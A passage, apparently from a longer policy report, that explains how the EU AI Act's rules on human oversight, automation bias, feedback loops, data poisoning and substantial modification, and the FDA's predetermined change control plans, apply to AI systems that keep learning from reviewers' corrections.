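The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and doesn't require anyone to measure that share. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions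 for areas such as policing and border control.

Being aware of automation bias may not help a clerk with a long queue. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Time pressure is one such cause, and the reviewers' employer controls it, while the provider usually doesn't.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. Recital 128, an explanatory passage of the act, describes continued learning as automatic adaptation. Cursor's cycle is closer to this than the mail-order company's monthly retraining, which a manager approves, so it is less clear whether the clause would cover the company's method.

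*Article 15* also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. It refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. This description fits a group with hundreds of fake accounts better than it fits a bribed clerk whose job is to correct letters.

The 2026 regulation also lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as health data, when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. It specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Subject to strict safeguards, a company could use this permission to check whether its reviewers' corrections treat some groups worse than others.

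### Approving changes in advance

In the US, a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application, which is a practical problem for regulating AI that keeps improving. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans. Its current guidance on them dates from August 2025 and is not binding. A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

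The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then release the planned changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The December 2024 text recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, all of which must stay within the device's intended use. Retraining on new data of the same kind can qualify, so a manufacturer could plan to retrain on clinicians' corrections.

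The manufacturer should state how often it expects to update the device and whether people or software will release the updates. The FDA will consider automatic updates but notes that they add complexity and suggests limiting how far they can change the device. It also asks how the manufacturer will prevent a gain in one measure from causing an unacceptable loss in another, for example when a device detects more illness but raises more false alarms. After an update, the manufacturer should tell users what changed and keep monitoring the device.

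The EU has a similar rule. Under *Article 43*, a high-risk system that is substantially modified must be assessed again for compliance with the act. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. But for all the uses in Annex III except biometrics, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so nobody independent has to approve the planned changes before release.
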